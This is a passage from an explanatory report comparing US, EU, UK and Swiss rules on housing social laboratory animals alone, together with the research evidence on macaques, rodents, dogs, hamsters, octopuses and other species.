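Lee and colleagues found that paired female long-tailed macaques did about as well with bars between them as without. The researchers filmed them with the bars in place, just after removing the bars, a month later, and after putting the bars back. Grooming increased when the bars were first removed, but the increase did not last the month. Abnormal behaviour, signs of tension, inactivity and aggression did not differ significantly between the phases. Even when full contact was possible, the partners chose to spend only about half their time in the same cage.

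This is weak evidence that the species differ. Twelve pairs are too few to show that two arrangements are equally good. The females never lived alone during the study, so the study does not show how much better bars are than no contact. The barriers also differed, since the long-tailed females could groom each other through widely spaced bars and Charbonneau's males had only limited touch through a grate. A fair test would give both species the same barrier. Until then, it seems reasonable to treat mesh as second best for rhesus macaques and to leave the question open for long-tailed ones.

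### Whether self-harm fell after the 1985 amendment

In *Self-harm in laboratory-housed primates*, Balcombe, Ferdowsian and Durham (2011) tried to assess whether the amendment had worked by comparing how often primates harmed themselves before and after it. They found 139 published studies that reported self-harm, but could estimate a rate from only 9 of them. That was too few for a rigorous comparison, so they could not tell whether the rate had changed. They blamed inadequate record keeping.

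Answering the question would have required rates of self-injury from the same colonies before and after the change, measured with one definition and a known number of observation hours. It would also have required each monkey's sex, age, upbringing and housing history, which may all affect the rate. The 1991 rule requires a written plan and records of exemptions, but not counts of self-injury.

Ordinary observation, such as watching each monkey for five minutes a month, would probably have missed most self-biting. *A Study of Spontaneous Self-Injurious Behavior and Neuroimaging in Rhesus Macaques* (2025) filmed ten monkeys that injured themselves. An episode of biting lasted 1.5 seconds on average, and episodes came in clusters with quiet periods before and after. Wounds do appear in veterinary records, but a law that makes staff more alert to distress could increase the number of recorded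 cases even while the true number falls.

Deaths can distort the figures in the other direction. Horton describes a healthy five-year-old macaque whose self-injury was mild and took up about 0.5 percent of its time. The laboratory killed it 11 days after the behaviour began. A survey the following month would have counted one fewer self-injuring monkey, even though nothing had improved.

Researchers would also need to observe many monkeys. Suppose that 14 percent of single monkeys and 2 percent of paired ones bite themselves, that living alone causes the whole difference, and that the law cuts the share living alone from a half to a quarter. The overall rate would then fall from 8 percent to 5 percent. Researchers would need to observe about 1,050 monkeys in each period to have a good chance of detecting that fall.

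The law applied to all US laboratories at once, leaving none for comparison, so even a clear fall in self-biting could have had another cause, such as less nursery rearing. But facilities moved monkeys from single cages into pairs at different times. If self-biting fell at each facility soon after the change, that would be good evidence that companionship caused the fall. To attribute the fall to the law, researchers would also have to show that the facilities changed their housing because of it.

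## The European rule: Directive 2010/63/EU

European law requires laboratories to give social animals company, a requirement USDA declined to adopt in 1991. A laboratory that wants a scientific exemption must normally get it from a government-designated authority rather than its own committee. The grounds for exemption are broad, though, and the directive sets no limit in days or months on how long a monkey may live alone.

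### From advice to law

The European Community, the EU's forerunner, adopted an earlier directive on laboratory animals, 86/609/EEC, on 24 November 1986. A directive requires Member States to pass national laws that achieve a set result. Directive 86/609/EEC implemented a convention of the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation of European countries. It required Member States to keep restrictions on an animal's ability to meet its bodily and behavioural needs to an absolute minimum, but the housing details were in an annex of guidelines.

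Some countries also had their own advice. The British Home Office said in a 1989 code that primates should have the opportunity for social interaction, according to a government answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the UK Parliament.

The countries in the convention agreed new housing guidelines on 15 June 2006, and the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 June 2007* (2007) passed them on to Member States. Its sentence on social housing is almost the same as the one now in law, but it says that animals "should" live in stable groups of compatible individuals. The Commission asked governments only to "pay regard" to the guidelines.

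The directive of 22 September 2010 made housing standards binding by changing "should" to "shall". The European Union's first main reason was that some national requirements had fallen behind research on how housing affects animals and experimental results. The second was that differences between countries distorted the internal market, presumably because laboratories with low standards had lower costs. The directive's legal basis is the EU's power to regulate that market, although the EU also calls animal welfare one of its values in the preamble.

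The concern with the market helps explain why the directive limits stricter national rules as well as lax ones. Member States may keep stricter rules that were in force on 9 November 2010, but they may not add new ones. One country cannot amend the directive alone, but the EU can normally amend such a directive without unanimity. The campaign group Eurogroup for Animals therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects that a country wanting to improve housing now needs the agreement of all the others. A country could perhaps still improve housing somewhat by granting fewer exemptions, since the directive permits exemptions but does not require them.

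The directive's sentence on social housing leaves out some useful detail from the European Commission's earlier advice. The Commission had wanted researchers to consult an animal technician and a welfare adviser before housing an animal alone for an experiment, and laboratories to provide extra resources for the care of such animals. It had also advised laboratories to buy compatible animals, which would ease the shortage of partners that keeps many monkeys alone.

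The directive took effect on 1 January 2013, but the last Member State did not pass its national law until 2015. The common housing standards came into force in January 2017, more than six years after the EU adopted them.

### What the directive requires

The main rule, in section 3.3(a) of Annex III, requires animals, "except those which are naturally solitary", to live "in stable groups of compatible individuals". The directive applies to live vertebrates, including fish, and to cephalopods such as octopuses. It does not define "naturally solitary", so someone must classify each species. Annex III also has tables of enclosure sizes for the common laboratory species, and the EU added more species in 2024.

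The requirement that groups be "stable" fits the evidence that repeated separations and new partners are stressful. It arguably rules out giving a monkey a series of unfamiliar companions. It may also count against separating pairs every night, though the directive does not mention keeping animals together for only part of the day. A pair can count as a group, since the smallest enclosure for macaques holds up to two animals aged three or more.

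When single housing is allowed, the European Union requires laboratories to limit it to "the minimum period necessary" and to maintain "visual, auditory, olfactory and/or tactile contact". The "and/or" makes the second requirement ambiguous. It was probably meant to preserve as many kinds of contact as possible, but a laboratory could argue that smell alone is enough. On that reading, the European rule is weaker than the American one, which normally requires both sight and sound. The 2007 advice was to maintain all four kinds of contact "where possible".

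The tables for macaques and several other primates also restrict single housing to "exceptional circumstances". This should mean that an ordinary scientific reason is not enough. But the directive does not define the phrase, so an authority could treat any case it has exempted as exceptional.

The minimum enclosure sizes may do more to discourage single housing than this phrase does. The European Union's table requires at least 2 square metres of floor, 3.6 cubic metres of volume and 1.8 metres of height for adult macaques, whether the enclosure holds one animal or two. A laboratory that separates a pair therefore needs twice as much space. The American table requires twice as much floor for a pair as for a single macaque, so separating them takes no extra floor. The European table was probably not designed to encourage pair housing, but it makes housing macaques in pairs cheaper than housing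 them singly. An exemption can also cover enclosure size, so a laboratory might not have to provide all the extra space.

Annex III also bars laboratories from separating macaques, baboons, marmosets or tamarins from their mothers before 8 months of age, or squirrel monkeys before 6 months. The American regulation requires special attention for infants but sets no minimum age for separation.

The directive allows a laboratory to house a dog alone for no more than 4 hours at a time and a cat for no more than 24. A laboratory may house a repeatedly aggressive cat alone only if the staff cannot find a compatible companion, and it must check cats in pairs and groups for social stress at least weekly. The directive sets no limit in hours for primates, although its preamble cites their highly developed social skills as a reason for special concern.

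### How a laboratory gets an exemption

Article 33(3) lets Member States allow exemptions "for scientific, animal-welfare or animal-health reasons". These exemptions can release a laboratory from Annex III and from the general duty to provide suitable accommodation and care, but not from the article's separate duty to minimise restrictions on an animal's bodily and behavioural needs. On a plain reading, a laboratory allowed to house a monkey alone must therefore still consider giving it part-time company or letting it touch another monkey through mesh.

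If the reason is scientific, the exemption goes through project authorisation. The European Union does not allow a project to start until a "competent authority", a body designated by the Member State, has evaluated and authorised it. The process has several steps:

1. The laboratory submits a project proposal that includes the housing and care of the animals, a summary for the public, and a proposed severity for each procedure.
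2. The authority checks that the project needs animals, uses as few as possible and treats them as humanely as possible.
3. It assesses the laboratory's justification for any exemption under Article 33.
4. It weighs the harm to the animals against the expected benefit of the whole project.
5. It decides within 40 working days, or 55 if the project is complex, and may authorise the project for up to five years.

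In the harm-benefit analysis, the authority must judge whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' suffering, pain and distress, "taking into account ethical considerations". The outcome must be one that may ultimately benefit people, animals or the environment. The distress of living alone counts as a harm in this analysis.

This analysis is a poor test of single housing because it applies to the whole project. If an HIV vaccine could save many lives, the project might pass even if isolating the monkeys contributed nothing to it. The second and third steps matter more here because they allow the authority to ask whether the same experiment would work with the monkeys in pairs, and to refuse the exemption while approving the rest of the project.

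Suppose the SIV laboratory applies to a European authority to keep a macaque alone for two years. The authority could require the laboratory to house the macaque with others until the day of infection, or to infect two macaques at the same time and house them together. The authority must be impartial and must consider expertise in the care of the species. A US committee could impose the same conditions, but it belongs to the facility that wants to do the experiment.

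Once a project has started, the European system is less demanding than the US one. If the authority approves housing the macaque alone for two years, the directive does not require it to review the exemption during that time, whereas a US committee would have to review it after one year. The people responsible for the project must still stop any unnecessary distress, and an internal animal-welfare body must follow the project and advise on improvements. If the macaque starts pulling out its hair in the seventh month, they should reconsider its housing, but they could conclude that the authorised experiment makes the distress necessary.

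Every project that uses primates must have a retrospective assessment, in which the authority looks at whether the project achieved its aims, how much harm it did and what could be done better. The assessment comes too late to help the macaque, but it could show that single housing was unnecessary and make the next exemption harder to get. Each primate also has a personal file that must include relevant social information. If staff record housing there, an authority can see how long the animal has lived alone across several projects.

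Exemptions for welfare or health reasons are different because staff cannot always predict when they will be needed. If two macaques fight, staff cannot wait 40 working days for permission to separate them. The directive leaves the approval process for these exemptions to Member States.

### How the directive grades isolation

Annex VIII grades procedures as mild, moderate or severe by the worst effects an individual animal is likely to suffer, after the laboratory has done what it can to reduce them. Procedures done entirely under anaesthesia from which the animal never wakes are classed separately. The European Union gives examples of each grade, and two concern isolation.

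| Grade | Example in Annex VIII |
|---|---|
| Mild | Short-term deprivation of social partners, and short-term solitary caging of adult rats or mice of sociable strains |
| Moderate | None about isolation |
| Severe | Complete isolation of social species, such as dogs and primates, for prolonged periods |

The second example puts prolonged isolation in the same grade as inescapable electric shock and toxicity tests in which animals are expected to die, which is consistent with what the Wisconsin experiments found. But "complete isolation" seems to mean isolation housing, and most singly housed laboratory monkeys can see and hear others. Neither example covers a macaque caged alone for a year in a room with other macaques.

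Authorities have to grade that case using the general definitions, under which long-lasting mild distress makes a procedure moderate and long-lasting moderate distress makes it severe. A year alone should therefore be graded at least moderate if it causes even mild distress throughout, and severe if it causes moderate distress throughout. Under the annex, authorities also have to consider whether housing restrictions prevent natural behaviour. An authority that graded such a project only by its injections and blood samples would leave out part of the harm.

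A laboratory may not normally reuse an animal after a procedure that turned out to be severe. The directive also bans procedures causing severe suffering that is likely to be "long-lasting" and impossible to relieve, unless a Member State uses a safeguard clause. No Member State used any of the directive's safeguard clauses in its first ten years, according to the European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024).

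The ban would probably prevent anyone from repeating Harlow's 12-month isolation of infants, but it is less clear whether it would prevent a six-month isolation. The six-month isolates that received younger companions recovered well, so a researcher could argue that their suffering could be ameliorated. The opposing argument is that nothing relieved their suffering during the six months in the chamber, and this argument seems closer to the purpose of the ban.

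The grades apply only to procedures, meaning uses of an animal for science or education that may cause at least as much distress as a competently given injection. A monkey living alone between experiments for lack of a partner would have no severity grade. A shortage of partners is also not among the grounds in Article 33(3), so the laboratory would be in breach unless it had a welfare or health reason for housing the monkey alone.

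### How Member States apply the rule

According to the European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2020), a summary of the European Commission's first implementation report, every Member State changed its law, but some changed theirs much more than others, partly because they had applied the 1986 directive differently. By April 2024, the Commission had closed its checks and legal cases on national laws for 23 Member States and was still pursuing four.

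The second report covers 2018 to 2022 in the 27 Member States and Norway, which together had 363 authorities that evaluated projects. Spain had 93 and France had 89, while Denmark, Ireland and Italy had one each. The Commission warns that having many authorities increases the risk of inconsistent decisions, particularly if each evaluates few projects. An authority that rarely evaluates primate projects may have little basis for questioning a researcher who says that monkeys must live alone.

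Some authorities also sit within a single establishment. Belgium had 11 of these, and they appear from the figures to have authorised projects as well as evaluated them. The directive still requires them to be impartial, but this arrangement is not very different from an American committee.

Inspection also varies by country. Authorities must inspect every establishment that breeds, supplies or uses primates at least once a year, and must make an "appropriate proportion" of all inspections without warning. In 2022 about a third of inspections were unannounced, but eight countries made no unannounced visits, including three that reported no inspections. Only 12 countries reported having active users, breeders or suppliers of primates, so some of these gaps may not affect primates.

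The Commission confirms that Member States granted exemptions for single housing, but it gives no numbers. It asks countries only for the types of circumstances in which they grant exemptions. The directive's *Final Provisions* require detailed yearly information on exemptions concerning methods of killing, but not on exemptions for single housing.

### The British version

The UK kept the European rule after leaving the EU. The Animals in Science Regulation Policy Unit's *Code of practice for the care and accommodation of animals* (2026) came into force on 25 June 2026 and replaced the Animals in Science Regulation Unit's *Code of Practice for the Housing and Care of Animals* (2014). The new code's sentence on stable groups is the same as the directive's. The main change is that the government now publishes its best-practice advice separately, so the code contains only mandatory standards.

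The code is clearer than the directive in some respects. It defines an animal as singly housed if no other animal can physically share its space, however much other contact it has. A macaque that can groom its neighbour through mesh is therefore singly housed, and the laboratory needs to justify this. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey.

The code also explains who approves single housing:

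- **For an experiment:** the establishment's own ethical review body assesses the case first, and then the Home Office regulator must approve it and specify it in a licence.
- **For veterinary treatment:** a veterinary surgeon can separate an animal without licence approval, for example to make it rest.
- **For a short, isolated welfare problem:** the establishment's named veterinarian and animal care officer normally agree on it and keep a record for the regulator.

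The code's example of the last case is a mouse that was the only pup in its litter and briefly has no companion after weaning. If a strain often produces single pups, the problem is predictable and the establishment may need a licence for it. This is a sensible way to stop emergency exemptions from becoming routine, and the directive has nothing as specific.

The code may be weaker on primates. It allows single housing only in exceptional circumstances, either for the animal's health or welfare or because a project licence permits it. This could mean that the licence must identify an exceptional circumstance, or that the licence's permission is enough by itself, in which case the word "exceptional" adds little.

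Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but courts can take it into account, and it is likely to breach the establishment's licence. Laboratories also answer to their research funders. The NC3Rs, a UK centre for alternatives to animal experiments, wrote *Non-human primate accommodation, care and use* (2017) with research funders. These guidelines require social housing and go beyond the legal minimum. Funders can raise standards this way without a change in the law, but only for the laboratories they fund.

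### The European and American rules compared

| | EU directive | US regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Species covered | Vertebrates and cephalopods, except naturally solitary species | Primates known to live in groups in nature |
| Default | Stable groups of compatible animals | A plan that addresses social needs |
| Grounds for exemption | Scientific, welfare or health reasons; for many primates, only in exceptional circumstances | Aggression, weakness or contagious disease under the plan; health, well-being or scientific reasons by separate exemption |
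| Who decides | The competent authority for projects; Member States make arrangements for other cases | The facility's veterinarian or animal care committee |
| Contact that must remain | Sight, sound, smell "and/or" touch | Sight and sound, unless the veterinarian decides this would endanger the animal |
| Time limit | The minimum necessary; 4 hours for dogs and 24 for cats, but no figure for primates | None |
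| Review | A new authorisation after at most five years; retrospective assessment of every primate project | Every 30 days for a veterinarian's exemption unless the condition is permanent; at least yearly for a committee's |

The European rule is stronger overall, mainly because it makes social housing the default and has an authority decide on scientific exemptions. The American rule has stronger review requirements. A European authority could easily make yearly review a condition of a project, which would probably help monkeys in long experiments more than a retrospective assessment does.

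### Undefined reasons and unlimited time

The directive does not define "scientific reasons", though it uses stricter wording elsewhere. To use a monkey at all, a laboratory must show that it could not achieve the purpose of the experiment with any other species. To use an animal caught in the wild, it must show that it could not do so with an animal bred for research. The EU could have required laboratories to show that an experiment would fail if the animals had company, but Article 33(3) requires only a reason.

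A strict authority can still apply something close to that test. The directive requires laboratories to reduce distress to the minimum and to choose the procedures that cause the least suffering and are likely to give satisfactory results. If paired macaques would give equally good data, keeping them alone seems unlikely to meet these requirements. But an authority has to combine several articles to reach this conclusion, and a more lenient authority can accept single housing because it is usual in the field.

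The Directive also sets no maximum time for housing an animal alone, which causes a similar problem. The "minimum period necessary" depends on the experiment, so a longer experiment justifies a longer period alone. When an authorisation runs out after five years, the laboratory can apply for another. A macaque could spend most of its adult life alone if the period was found necessary each time.

A fixed limit for primates carries risks. Laboratories might treat a limit of 60 days as permission to use all 60, or put a monkey with an unsuitable partner on day 59 to avoid a violation. The EU set limits for dogs and cats despite such risks, but macaques are probably more likely than laboratory beagles to injure a new companion. A deadline for review would avoid most of these risks. After 60 days, for example, the authority could require the laboratory to show which partners it had tried and why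 the monkey still had to be alone for the experiment.

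## Other social species and solitary species: who is covered and how species are classified

Legal protection against being housed alone depends only loosely on how social a species is. In the United States, a captive dolphin must normally have a companion, but the Animal Welfare Act does not cover laboratory-bred rats, whose wild relatives live in colonies. The European rule treats species more evenly, but it exempts "naturally solitary" ones without naming any. Evidence on hamsters, mice and octopuses suggests that this exemption is hard to apply, because an animal's need for company can also depend on its sex, age and strain, and on the time of year.

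### Dogs, marine mammals and birds in the United States

The 1985 amendment that introduced psychological well-being for primates required only exercise for dogs. The resulting rule, *§ 3.8 Exercise for dogs* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each facility to write an exercise plan and have its veterinarian approve it. Facilities may keep dogs in compatible groups, and a group with enough floor space needs no further exercise, but facilities do not have to give a dog a companion.

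A dog over 12 weeks old that lives alone is required to get regular exercise only if its enclosure has less than twice the minimum floor space. If it has no sensory contact with another dog, it must have friendly physical contact with people every day. The rules therefore allow a beagle that can hear other dogs to be kept alone in a double-sized run without ever leaving it or touching another dog.

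The strongest American social housing rule covers marine mammals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 3.109 Separation* (2001), those that are primarily social in the wild must share their enclosure with at least one compatible animal of the same or a related species. The attending veterinarian can make an exception for the animal's health or well-being after consulting the staff who care for or train it. Each separated animal must have a written plan that justifies the length of the separation, describes any enrichment and provides for periodic review.

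The marine mammal rule is close to the one that animal protection groups wanted for monkeys. USDA published it in January 2001, eleven months after the D.C. Circuit had upheld the weaker primate rule, so the agency evidently thought it could write a requirement with exceptions for a varied group of animals. The marine mammal rule also requires the facility to justify how long an animal will be alone, which the primate rule does not. It contains no scientific exemption, although a research facility's committee could perhaps approve one under the general regulation on exceptions. Most captive marine mammals live in aquariums, not laboratories, which probably made the rule easier to adopt.

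The first standards for birds came much later, in the Federal Register's *Standards for Birds Not Bred for Use in Research* (2023). Many of the comments on the proposal came from falconers and small businesses that breed pet birds. According to APHIS's *AWA Standards for Birds*, facilities that already had a licence or registration had until 21 August 2023 to comply, and new facilities had until 21 February 2024.

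The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specifications for the Humane Handling, Care, Treatment, and Transportation of Birds* repeats most of the primate rule, including the plan for social needs, the two exemptions, and the example of arthritis as a reason for separate housing.

A separate section, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 3.160*, goes further by requiring facilities to house "socially dependent birds, such as clutch-mates" in groups. It does not define the term, and if it means only young birds that hatched together, an adult parrot has just the weaker protection of the plan. The exceptions are also broad. A veterinarian can exempt a bird for "specific management needs", which could include a shortage of cages, and this section sets no date for reviewing the exemption.

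### Rats and mice bred for research

The Animal Welfare Act covers warm-blooded animals, but it excludes birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* that were bred for research. The exclusion depends on an animal's taxonomic group and origin, not its social needs. The Act covers a house mouse that researchers trapped in a barn, but not one from a breeding company. It also covers laboratory hamsters, which are usually described as solitary.

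The exclusion began as a USDA regulation. The definition in force in 1999 already left out these rats and mice (Federal Register, 1999). Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act itself in a farm bill that became law on 13 May 2002, according to a later USDA notice on govinfo. USDA can therefore no longer reverse it without Congress.

Rats and mice make up the great majority of laboratory mammals, and there is good evidence that company matters to rats. In *Social isolation dysregulates endocrine and behavioral stress*, Hermes and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned female rats of a tumour-prone strain to live alone or in groups of five for life. The isolated rats had 84 times the mammary tumour burden of the grouped rats and 3.3 times the risk of the most common malignant types. The effect could well be smaller in a less tumour-prone strain.

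Rats and mice in American laboratories still have some protection outside the Act. Facilities that receive federal health research funding or seek accreditation follow the *Guide*, which treats single housing of any social species as an exception. Universities then write their own rules. The University of Maine's *Guidelines on Social Housing of Animals* requires a scientific justification and the committee's approval before researchers can keep a social animal alone for an experiment for longer than a short recovery period. It apparently makes standing exceptions for unfamiliar male mice and intact (uncastrated) male rabbits. USDA inspectors have no authority over how such a policy treats purpose-bred mice.

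### Rodents, rabbits and dogs in Europe

Europe's general rule on housing animals in stable, compatible groups applies to rodents and rabbits as well as monkeys. According to *Challenges and opportunities of implementing EU standards for social housing of rodents* (Winnicker, 2013), the main change for rats and mice is that social housing became the default, where earlier guidance had only recommended it.

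Winnicker also praises the directive's note on rats in long studies. Rats grow, so a group that fitted its cage at the start may be too crowded by the end. Laws rarely rank company above cage size, but in this case the European Union tells laboratories to give priority to keeping the group together, even if each rat then has less than the minimum space.

The tables for rabbits work much like those for macaques. The minimum floor area is 3,500 square centimetres for either one rabbit under 3 kilograms or two "socially harmonious" rabbits together. Each adult male ferret, by contrast, needs 6,000 square centimetres whether he is housed alone or with others.

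Dogs have the clearest limit, at most 4 hours alone at a time. Scientific exemptions can override it, and a survey of drug-safety laboratories gives an idea of how often dogs are separated from their companions in practice. *Social housing of non-rodents during cardiovascular recordings in safety pharmacology* (Prior, Bottomley and colleagues, 2016) collected answers from 39 sites, about half of them in Europe. The sites measure an animal's heart rate and blood pressure by telemetry, using a device on or inside the body that transmits the readings.

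In studies devoted to such measurements, 84 percent of respondents housed dogs together for all or most of the day when they were not recording, but only 20 percent did so on recording days. For minipigs, the share fell from 67 to 20 percent. The main reason was that older equipment could not distinguish the signals of two animals in one pen. Laboratories also worried that playing or fighting would make the readings too variable. But of the ten respondents who had recorded dogs housed together, nine found the data at least as good as data from dogs alone.

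These are opinions from people who had chosen to try it, and the survey did not collect measurements. But they weaken the scientific case for separating dogs, and newer equipment weakens it further. Seven of the nine respondents who housed animals together while recording were in Europe, which is consistent with the stricter rule having some effect.

### Fish, cephalopods and songbirds since 2024

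The European directive has covered fish, birds and cephalopods from the start, but in 2010 the EU thought it knew too little to set detailed standards for some of them. *Revision of Annexes III and IV of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2023), an opinion from SCHEER, the EU's scientific committee on health and environmental risks, reviewed housing for zebrafish and songbirds. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* followed in March 2024. It required member states to adopt the necessary laws by 4 December 2025 and apply them from 4 December 2026.

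For zebrafish, the new text requires laboratories to avoid "prolonged single housing" but does not define "prolonged". The general rule still applies, so a laboratory needs a permitted reason to keep a zebrafish alone even briefly. The numerical limits concern crowding, with a maximum of 10 adults per litre and a minimum tank size of one litre.

Cephalopod housing must take into account whether the species lives in groups or alone, but the laboratory and the authority must classify each species, as under the original directive. The table of tank sizes doesn't classify them either. An octopus with a body up to 10 centimetres long needs 2,000 square centimetres of water surface, and each additional octopus in the tank adds 600. The European Commission thus provides for group housing of an animal that most people regard as solitary. For the youngest squid and octopuses, it also requires methods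 to limit visual contact between them.

The songbird tables come closest to accounting for the different arrangements one species can need. A great tit or blue tit that lives alone needs 3 square metres. A male and female together need 2 square metres each, and birds in a single-sex group of two to ten need 1 square metre each. Larger groups require a monitoring schedule to catch aggression. The starling table has no separate figure for a lone bird and starts with groups of "up to 6".

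| Animal in a laboratory | US Animal Welfare Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Exercise plan; company optional | Company; at most 4 hours alone |
| Rat or mouse bred for research | Not covered | Stable, compatible group |
| Wild-caught starling | Plan for social needs | Stable, compatible group |
| Zebrafish | Not covered | Group; no prolonged single housing |
| Octopus | Not covered | Depends on the habits of the species |
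| Fruit fly or roundworm | Not covered | Not covered |

### Social animals in Swiss law

Switzerland protects social species in homes, farms and zoos as well as laboratories. The Swiss Federal Council's *Tierschutzverordnung* (2008), the country's animal protection ordinance, applies to vertebrates, cephalopods and some crustaceans, including lobsters and crabs. Article 13 requires keepers to give animals of social species adequate contact with others of their own species. Article 14 allows departures from the housing rules only for medical reasons or disease control, but laboratories may still be able to get a scientific exemption through the separate licensing system for animal experiments.

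The country's veterinary office, the FSVO, says more simply that nobody may keep an animal of a social species alone. The article itself does not list the species. According to The Local's *Most people get pets to counter their own loneliness*, guinea pigs, mice, gerbils, rats, degus, chinchillas and ferrets count as social in practice. Rabbits count only until they are eight weeks old, and golden hamsters should live alone.

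The ordinance requires that horses and their relatives each be able to see, hear and smell a conspecific. The Swiss Federal Council's *Tierschutzverordnung* (2024), an amendment from December of that year, defines in unusual detail which animals qualify. A horse's companion can be another horse, a mule or a hinny (the offspring of a stallion and a female donkey), but a horse and a donkey do not count as companions for each other. A mule's companion can be any of these animals. An owner therefore cannot satisfy the law with whatever animal is already in the next field, although the two companions do not have to share an enclosure or touch.

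### How a species comes to be called solitary

Biologists usually call a species solitary if its adults forage, nest or sleep alone in the wild. But an animal may live alone because food is scattered or a burrow has room for only one, and neither reason applies in a laboratory. An animal that forages alone may also know its neighbours well and meet them often.

To decide how to house an animal, a laboratory needs to know whether the animal tolerates company in a cage and whether it does better with company. Field observations provide only indirect evidence of either. The European directive nevertheless bases its exemption from group housing solely on whether animals are naturally solitary. Once a laboratory has classified a species as solitary, it no longer has to provide a group, even if no one has tested the individual animals.

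Wrongly classifying a solitary species as social is usually easier to correct than the reverse. The laboratory must look for compatible partners and will find none, which takes time and causes some injuries. The harm can be much greater in species whose members kill each other quickly, so a cautious rule would require evidence from captivity before any trial.

### Syrian hamsters

The Syrian (golden) hamster is the standard example of a solitary laboratory mammal. *Notes on the current distribution and the ecology of wild golden hamsters* (Gattermann et al., 2001) reports an examination of 30 burrows near the border of Turkey and Syria, which found no more than one adult in any occupied burrow. Adult females attack males for most of their four-day reproductive cycle and accept them only around the time they can mate.

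Captive hamsters are more tolerant than this suggests. Ross, Norvelle and colleagues (2017), in *Social housing and social isolation*, kept males and females either alone or in stable groups of five for four weeks. None of the grouped hamsters suffered wounds. Cortisol levels in blood and droppings did not differ between the two kinds of housing. The grouped hamsters had more body fat, and their thymus glands had shrunk a little, which can be a sign of stress.

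The same laboratory had found that hamsters came to prefer a place where they had met and fought another hamster, whether they had won or lost. This suggests that hamsters don't simply want to be left alone, but they may seek encounters without wanting a permanent cage-mate. Four weeks is also short compared with a hamster's life of about two years. The evidence supports letting laboratories keep peaceful groups together, but gives little reason to require company for hamsters that live alone.

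The European Union's table for hamsters does not distinguish Syrian hamsters from other species or identify any hamster as solitary, which fits this uncertainty, perhaps by accident. The smallest permitted enclosure, 800 square centimetres, has room for three adults weighing over 100 grams. Breeders may keep 15 newly weaned hamsters weighing less than 60 grams in an enclosure of 1,500 square centimetres.

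### Male laboratory mice

House mice are a social species, but the sexes live differently. Wild females often nest together and nurse each other's young, while a dominant male defends a territory and drives out rival adult males. In a laboratory cage, the losing male cannot escape. Males that fight can wound each other badly, so many facilities house them alone.

Some evidence suggests that male mice prefer company. In *Preference for social contact versus environmental enrichment in male laboratory mice* (2004), Van Loo and colleagues let males choose where to sleep. When conditions were otherwise similar, the males preferred to sleep close to another male. The two could not fight during the test, though, so the result may show only that males prefer company when fighting is impossible.

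It is less clear that living alone distresses male mice. Hunt and Hambly (2006) measured the stress hormone corticosterone in droppings and reported the result in their title, *Faecal corticosterone concentrations indicate that separately housed male mice are not more stressed*. One hormone is a narrow measure of welfare, but its level would probably differ if living alone were as bad for male mice as it seems to be for macaques.

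Good management can prevent some fighting. Van Loo and colleagues found less aggression among males in groups of three than in larger groups. In another experiment, fighting after cage cleaning fell when staff moved the old nesting material into the clean cage, and seemed to get worse when they moved soiled sawdust. Fighting also depends on strain. BALB/c males can often live together peacefully, whereas SJL males are notorious for fighting.

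Housing all male mice alone would therefore deprive many of company they could safely have, while never separating them would leave some with serious wounds. The word "compatible" in the European rule handles this fairly well. Company is the default for mice of both sexes, but a laboratory can, on welfare grounds, separate males that fight. The University of Maine's exception for unfamiliar males is also sensible, as long as staff keep familiar ones together.

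### Octopuses

Octopuses are more clearly solitary than hamsters. Most octopus species live alone, and large octopuses sometimes eat smaller ones, so wrongly housing them together can result in a death.

But there are about 300 species of octopus, and they differ in how well they tolerate each other. Edsinger, Pnini and colleagues (2020), in *Social tolerance in Octopus laqueus*, kept a small Japanese species in shared tanks. The animals tolerated each other and sometimes shared dens, usually without cannibalism. When an empty den was available, they often chose to occupy it alone. This suggests that they tolerate company but don't need it. A laboratory could keep *O. laqueus* in groups if every animal had its own den, but housing one alone would probably do it little harm.

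The other animal's sex may matter too. In *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, Edsinger and Dölen (2018) put California two-spot octopuses in a tank with three connected chambers, one of which held another octopus under a perforated pot. The octopuses spent extra time near a female but not near a male. After a bath containing the drug MDMA, four octopuses also spent more time with a male. An octopus that normally avoids males therefore seems to have the neural mechanisms for approaching them, but a test on four drugged animals doesn't show how they would like to live.

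### Primates that forage alone

Mouse lemurs, galagos and orangutans forage largely alone, so on a strict reading the American provision on social grouping may not cover them. In 1999, the American Society of Primatologists wanted USDA to close this gap.

The grey mouse lemur of Madagascar, which some laboratories use to study ageing, is hard to classify. It looks for food alone at night, but females commonly sleep by day in groups with their relatives, while males more often sleep alone. Perret (1998), in *Energetic advantage of nest-sharing in a solitary primate*, measured the oxygen consumption of captive mouse lemurs and found that they used less energy at rest when they shared a nest. A laboratory could probably meet this need by providing a shared nest box by day and separate feeding areas at night. The European directive allows for only two categories, social and solitary, and neither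 describes an animal that is solitary for half of each day.

### Sex, age, strain and season

Sex matters in mice and mouse lemurs, and the songbird tables include an allowance for it in tits. Age matters because even solitary mammals begin life in a litter. Young hamsters play and sleep together for weeks before they start to fight, so a laboratory that separated them at weaning because the species is solitary would be treating juveniles as if they were adults.

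A species can be social in one season and solitary in another. Female meadow voles, North American relatives of the lemming, defend territories in summer and share nests in winter. Beery, Loo and Zucker (2008), in *Day length and estradiol affect same-sex affiliative behavior in the female meadow vole*, reproduced part of this change indoors by altering the lighting. Females kept under short, winter-length days spent more time huddling with a female partner than females kept under long, summer-length days. A laboratory could therefore change how sociable its voles are by changing the lighting schedule.

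A list of solitary species cannot capture differences by sex, age and individual. It would be more accurate to start from what is known about animals of that species, sex and age, introduce a companion where the risk of injury is low, and then watch how the individuals behave. This takes skilled staff and is harder for inspectors to check than a list. A list could still serve as a starting point, particularly for species such as octopuses, in which a failed introduction may be fatal.

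### Fruit flies and roundworms

The laws of the United States, the EU and Switzerland do not cover the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* or the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Laboratories keep both species in enormous numbers and may house them alone for any length of time without justifying or recording it, although both change when they live alone.

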